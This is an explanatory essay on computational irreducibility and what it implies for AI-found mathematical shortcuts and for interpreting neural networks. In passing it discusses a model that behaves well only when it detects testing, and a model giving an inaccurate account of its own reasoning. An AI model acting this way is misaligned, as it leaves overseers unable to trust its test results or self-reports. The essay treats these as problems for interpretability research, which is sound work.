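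The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns polynomial maps that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. Each map has a determinant that measures how much it stretches space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another polynomial map undoes the first. In July 2026 an AI model's counterexample showed that this is false in three or more dimensions.

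A counterexample is easy to check by multiplying out the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place, but discovering a counterexample is much harder. Even if the polynomials have degree at most 5 and every coefficient is −1, 0 or 1, there are about 10⁸⁰ possible maps in three dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao thought it "highly unlikely" that brute force had found the counterexample, according to The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter.

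The model therefore avoided nearly all of a vast search, but only for one problem, and a shortcut for a process has to work for every number of steps. The search was also only one way to settle the question, so avoiding it does not mean that any computation had a shortcut. Similarly, a proof that rule 30's centre column never repeats could be short and still give no faster way to find the column's billionth cell.

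### Wolfram's position in 2026

Wolfram's recent essays put less weight on irreducibility as a barrier to mathematics. In *Towards a Theory of Bugs* he repeats his view that mathematicians mostly choose questions that avoid irreducibility, and concludes that one can reasonably expect proofs of manageable length. This fits the results of 2026 much better than his forecast did. He also says that surprises like the Turing machine's are not very common in mainstream mathematics. The Algorithmic Bridge reports that two more conjectures, one of them 153 years old, were announced to be false within ten days of the essay.

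Wolfram's *What's the Future for Pure Math Research in the Age of AI?* (September 2026) gave a different reason why people still matter. He finds AI most useful for searching the mathematical literature by theme and for combining results from different papers, which it can do easily and in large numbers. But he thinks great mathematics depends above all on the choice of questions, which come from human imagination. This is a view about the value of mathematics and doesn't bear on whether AI can find shortcuts.

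Wolfram still holds that no machine can skip the steps of an irreducible process, but that machines can find features of it that people would miss. A small example of such a feature, from his *What Is Ruliology?* (January 2026), is that when rule 73 starts from one black cell, black cells appear only in blocks of odd length. A network might detect a regularity like this without being able to predict individual cells, and someone could then try to prove it.

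### Shortcuts that AI has found

Some of the methods AI has found are full shortcuts, because they work for every input. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and an automatic test scores them, found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. The 3-SAT algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis are a much larger step than AlphaEvolve's result.

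These cases suggest that people have missed more shortcuts than they thought, at least in problems that allow many methods. They are weaker evidence about rule 30, which has far less structure for an algorithm to use. But the 3-SAT result weakens the argument that someone would have found a shortcut by now.

A language model that can write programs and proofs is much better at searching for shortcuts than the network Wolfram trained in 2024, so its failure to find one for rule 30 would be stronger evidence that none exists. To find out how much stronger, researchers could invent automata with hidden structure, like Moore's layered automata or the automaton that lists powers of 3, and count how many of the shortcuts the model finds without having read about them.

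## What irreducibility implies for explaining neural networks

People would also like to predict the networks that researchers train to find shortcuts. A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed function to the total. Anyone with a copy of the network can read every weight, and so can know its rule as completely as that of rule 30. Interpretability researchers try to work out from the weights how a network produces its outputs, partly to predict what it will do in situations nobody has tested. If networks are computationally irreducible, there may be no explanation that lets people predict their behaviour with less computation than running them.

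### Wolfram's minimal models

Wolfram makes the pessimistic case in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), where he looked for the simplest systems that can still learn. He first trained an ordinary network with about 100 weights to reproduce a function that jumps between 0 and 1. A sparser network, in which each neuron receives input from at most two others, learned the same function with about as many weights.

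He then replaced the numbers with black and white cells. In what he calls a rule array, cells update as in a cellular automaton, but each cell follows one of two rules at each step. These choices of rule play the role of the weights. Training changes one choice at random and keeps the change unless it makes the result worse. In one task, the two rules were 4 and 146, and the pattern from one black cell had to disappear after exactly 50 steps.

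This task has a simple solution. Under rule 4, a cell becomes or stays black if it was black and both its neighbours were white, and is white otherwise, so a single black cell stays in place forever. In the solution, every cell follows rule 4, except that the black cell follows rule 146 at the step when the pattern should end. Rule 146 turns a black cell white if both its neighbours are white, and the neighbours stay white under rule 4, so no black cell is left.

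Random changes normally miss this solution and lead instead to arrays whose complicated patterns happen to die out at the right moment. Different runs produce different arrays. In another experiment, each cell applied either AND or XOR. After 50,000 random changes, the array fairly closely reproduced the function that the ordinary network had learned, but Wolfram again could not identify a mechanism.

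He concludes that training finds a computation that "just happens to achieve the right results". He thinks irreducibility makes this possible by supplying a great variety of behaviour to choose from and enough randomness to keep the search from getting stuck. He also thinks it means people can expect limited pockets of reducibility in a trained network, but no "general narrative explanation" of what it does. When he made small changes to an array's input, he found no simple way to characterise which ones would alter the output.

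The experiments show that a simple search can succeed without finding a simple solution. They are weaker evidence that the solutions have no explanation, because Wolfram judged the arrays by eye, and the table of powers of 3 in base 6 also looks unstructured to anyone who doesn't know what it lists. Probably far more messy arrays than tidy ones meet a given target, so a random search would mostly find messy ones. The methods used to train real networks may tend to find different kinds of solutions.

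### The comparison with brains and ecosystems

In the post *The limited upside of interpretability*, Park (2022) reached a similar conclusion by analogy about future AI systems with very general abilities. Park argues that large networks resemble living things because a simple process of improvement has given both an enormously complex structure. He accepts Beckage and colleagues' argument that ecosystems are irreducible, and thinks their reasons also apply to an AI system and its surroundings. If so, the most efficient way to predict such a system would be to run it in the exact environment where people will use it. Park therefore prefers safety plans that rely on simple general models, such as those of game theory, and that limit what the system can do.

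Park's cautionary example is the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion European programme that set out to simulate the brain. He blames its failure on irreducibility, but irreducibility would not prevent a step-by-step simulation. The neuroscientist he quotes objected that a large simulation was "radically premature", which is a complaint about missing knowledge. The analogy with ecosystems is also weak, because none of the reasons Beckage and colleagues give establishes that ecosystems are irreducible.

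A commenter called Erik replied that interpretability researchers do not have to predict everything a system does. Nobody can predict the moves of DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero without running it, but anyone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. In the same way, researchers might use details from inside a network to answer a coarse question, such as whether it contains a computation that checks for signs that the network is being tested. Erik admitted that this example was unrealistically optimistic, but saw nothing in Park's argument to rule it out.

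People could also predict AlphaZero's wins from its past results. Erik also pointed out that looking inside a system matters more when running it is dangerous or uninformative. Tests would not reveal, for example, that a system behaves well only during tests.

Erik and another commenter, Beren, who had worked in neuroscience, also argued that networks are much easier to study than brains. Researchers know a network's complete wiring, its training method and its training data. They can read all its internal values at once, change any of them exactly and repeat the experiment on identical copies. Neuroscientists may spend months training mice and then record only a tiny fraction of what they would like to measure. Park had already acknowledged in the post that easier access would speed up the work, but he thought the underlying problem would remain.

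Beth, a third commenter, objected that the argument proves too much, because knowing someone's goals and habits allows many useful predictions even though people are very complex. Park agreed and said the hard part is identifying a system's intentions from its internal data.

Another reply was that "irreducible" treats a matter of degree as a yes-or-no property. Ecologists and chemists both use coarse models of complicated systems, but chemists' models work much better in new conditions, and nobody can say in advance which field interpretability will resemble. This is a fair criticism of how Park uses the word. Zwirn's definition is also yes-or-no, but it concerns the work needed to find exact states, so it doesn't imply that rough forecasts must fail.

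### How hard it is to find a circuit

Many interpretability researchers look for circuits, which are small parts of a network that are enough to produce some behaviour. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found that 26 of its 144 attention heads, the components that move information between words, were enough to preserve 87% of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" when the other heads were neutralised.

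Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, worked out how hard such searches are in general. They considered multi-layer perceptrons, a simple kind of network that also forms part of every transformer. For them, a circuit is a set of neurons that gives the same output as the whole network when all other neurons are removed. Some of their results are:

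| Task | For one given input | For all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a circuit of at most a given size | NP-complete | Probably harder still |
| Find a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a circuit and one neuron it cannot do without | Polynomial time | Open |
| Find neurons that respond to one set of examples and not to another | Polynomial time | Open |

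An NP-complete problem is NP-hard, but a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Here it would run the small circuit on the input and compare its output with the full network's. If the circuit has to work for all inputs, even checking it may be impractical.

*Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) proves that finding small circuits is hard by encoding a known NP-hard problem in a network. The problem is to find k people in a group who are all friends with one another. The network has one input neuron, one neuron for each person, one for each friendship and one output neuron. A friendship neuron is active only if the neurons of both friends are present, and the output neuron needs k(k − 1)/2 active friendship neurons. For k = 4, it needs six friendships, which involve at least four people, and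 exactly four only if all four are friends with one another. The network therefore has a circuit of 4 + 6 + 2 = 12 neurons exactly when the group contains four mutual friends. A fast way to find small circuits would also be a fast way to find groups of mutual friends.

Finding a circuit and one neuron that it needs is much easier. Suppose a network has a million neurons and gives a different output when they are all removed. If we remove them one by one, in any order, at some point removing the next neuron changes the output from right to wrong. To find such a point, we remove the first half of the neurons and run the network. If the output is still right, there is such a point in the second half, and otherwise there is one in the first half. Halving the range in this way about twenty times finds the neuron. The neurons left just before its removal form a circuit, but hundreds of thousands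 of them may do nothing useful.

According to Adolfi and colleagues, this explains some of the mixed results in the field. A popular automatic method removes components one at a time as long as the network's behaviour hardly changes. Since it runs in polynomial time, it probably cannot solve the hard problem, but it is well suited to the easy one. The circuits it finds may therefore include unnecessary parts, or match the network on the examples the researchers tried but fail on others.

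These results rule out more than small searches. Finding the smallest circuit stays hard for networks with few layers, and no fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest. Most of these results rest on the unproved assumption that P differs from NP. The result about few layers needs a stronger unproved assumption about which problems have no fast solution.

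The results are also about the worst case. In practice, people don't train networks to encode friendship puzzles, and an NP-hard problem can be easy in the cases that occur, as with the shortest tour through 85,900 points. For a single input, researchers could also translate the search into a logic problem like 3-SAT and use the well-developed programs for such problems. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but think the evidence so far is against it. Their strongest conclusion limits Erik and Beren's argument. Being able to read and change everything in a network makes each experiment easy to run, but it doesn't help much if the number of experiments grows exponentially.

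### Whether networks contain explanations

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) are more optimistic in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that a network that does well on new examples must have picked up some regularity in its training data, and that this regularity must be present in its internal computation. The computation is therefore already an implicit explanation of the network's behaviour, and researchers only have to extract it. An extracted explanation is faithful if it matches the network's internal values at intermediate steps as well as its final outputs.

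The best examples are small networks, such as one that Neel Nanda and colleagues studied in 2023. It had learned addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113. It was trained on about 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. At first it only memorised the answers, but with much more training, under a penalty on large weights, it learned to solve the rest.

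Nanda and colleagues found that a network trained to add numbers modulo 113 treats them as rotations. The number 100 becomes 100/113 of a full turn and 50 becomes 50/113. Together they make 150/113, which is one full turn plus 37/113, so the answer is 37. Training produced an understandable method here, although it wasn't designed to. This disproves any claim that training always produces a messy computation, but Wolfram's claim is only about what usually happens.

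Even if a network has picked up a regularity, we need a further assumption to conclude that people can understand how it works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise well, and call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They say that interpretability cannot succeed unless it is true. They also allow that networks may memorise some answers or rely on collections of unreliable rules of thumb.

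They equate structure with compressibility, and say that systems with structure are at least in principle more predictable than noise. But rule 30's centre column is extremely compressible, yet nobody knows a quick way to work out the value of a distant cell. A network could likewise follow a short algorithm whose results nobody can predict without running it.

To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers have to decide which of the network's internal values correspond to which steps of the proposed algorithm. Denis Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that, if there is no limit on how complicated this correspondence can be, almost any algorithm can match almost any network. In one experiment, they matched an algorithm for the Mary-and-John task to language models with random weights. The match was 100%, although those models could not do the task. A match is therefore informative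 only if the correspondence is simple, and there is no generally accepted measure of simplicity.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also stress that an explanation depends on how much precision one wants. They quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob, who says people can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision", and add that one must also choose how to measure precision. Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude something similar about coarse-graining, where people choose which features to keep but only some choices work.

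### How much of a network's behaviour researchers can explain

Researchers have begun to measure how much of a large model their methods capture. Many methods describe a network's internal values as combinations of features, patterns that are each active on only a few inputs and often correspond to a recognisable concept. In 2024 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used 16 million features to describe GPT-4's values at one point in the network. When this description replaced the real values, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's training computation.

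In 2025 Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic replaced every component of one type in an 18-layer language model with features. The resulting model predicted the same next word as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts.

They also developed circuit tracing, a method for explaining single answers. According to *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026), the method produces a graph for one prompt that links the words of the prompt, the active features and the possible next words, and weights each link by how much one influences the next. Jack Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, in 2025. They reported that it gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

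One of their successes was the sum 36 + 59. Some features estimated the total as roughly 92, while others computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together these gave 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1.

These figures do not measure how much of the behaviour people understand. A substitute can produce the same word through a different computation, and a graph that explains one answer may not explain the next. The method also corrects the substitute's errors separately for each prompt, so the features leave out part of the computation. But a quarter of prompts is far more than Wolfram's picture would suggest if "no general explanation" meant that almost nothing can be explained. It fits his weaker claim that explanations exist in limited pockets.

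Explanations also have to be useful. AxBench (Wu et al., 2025) compared ways of making a language model write about a chosen concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than every method that changed the model's internal values, and the feature-based methods were not competitive. Potts (2025), a co-author of AxBench, writes in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that the field's success stories are nevertheless increasing fast, although people outside it often respond with scepticism or dismissal.

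Another option is to train networks that are easier to explain. Later in 2025, Gao and colleagues trained language models in which nearly all the weights were zero. For simple tasks, the circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. This suggests that some of the complexity of ordinary networks comes from the training method rather than the tasks. But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability.

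### One input and all inputs

Running a network once takes a fixed number of operations for an input of a given length. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, so it needs about 350 billion multiplications and additions for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Modern hardware can do this in a moment. Irreducibility concerns how the work grows with the number of steps, but a single run has a fixed number of steps.

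The difficult part is summarising what a network does on all its inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens, so nobody can try them all. There is probably no general shortcut either. For example, any 3-SAT problem can be turned into a network whose inputs are the true-or-false values of the variables. The network needs only a few neurons for each condition, and it outputs 1 exactly when the values satisfy every condition. Running it on one choice of values is easy, but finding out whether it ever outputs 1 means solving the 3-SAT problem. If P differs from NP, no fast method can answer such questions for every network.

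For small networks, researchers can test how much computation an explanation saves. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues proved lower limits on the accuracy of 151 small transformers that had learned to pick the largest number in a list. The most direct proof runs the network on every possible list, and there are about 17 million lists of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. A shorter proof has to use some knowledge of how the network works, and proofs that used more of this knowledge gave tighter limits for their length.

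The main obstacle was the many small errors in the weights that had no apparent pattern. A short proof cannot track how these errors combine on each input, so it has to assume they add up in the worst way, which weakens the result. This is the clearest sign of something like irreducibility inside a network, since the part without a pattern can be handled exactly only by running it. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues similar guarantees for circuits found automatically.

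### Models that act over many steps

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. The number of times the model runs therefore grows with the length of the text. Can one find the thousandth token without producing the 999 before it? This is much closer to Wolfram's question about rule 30.

Some neural networks probably can't be predicted by a shortcut. If a network computes one step of rule 110 perfectly and its output is fed back in as the next input, it runs rule 110. Predicting it for every starting row is therefore P-complete, although each step is easy to explain. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that transformers able to write a polynomial number of intermediate tokens can solve every problem in P, so language models are powerful enough for this to happen. Like the rule 110 result, this is about what some models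 can do on some inputs, and it doesn't show that a model's answer to an ordinary question has no shortcut.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that interpretability explains the network and not the larger system around it, which may include a memory, a web browser or other models. That system's behaviour may be hard to see in any single run of the network. Park's argument is strongest here, because the system's behaviour also depends on an environment that nobody can describe completely in advance. But this lack of knowledge about the environment would limit predictions even if the network were perfectly reducible.

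Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives people a readable outline of a long computation. The outline can be wrong, as it was when Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it did addition. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought* looks for these errors by tracing the circuits behind selected sentences of the reasoning and comparing them with what the model wrote.

People who want to know how a model will behave rarely need to predict its exact words. They can run it many times and measure how often it does something, as Bedau suggested for gliders in the Game of Life. This works badly for rare behaviour. If a model does something harmful in one run out of a million, researchers need about three million runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once, and the runs have to resemble the situations in which people will use the model. Finding a specific internal cause, such as a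 feature that is active whenever the behaviour occurs, would be a shortcut, because researchers could look for it in runs where nothing went wrong. But even if every network has endless pockets of reducibility, as Wolfram believes, they may not cover the behaviour researchers want to predict.
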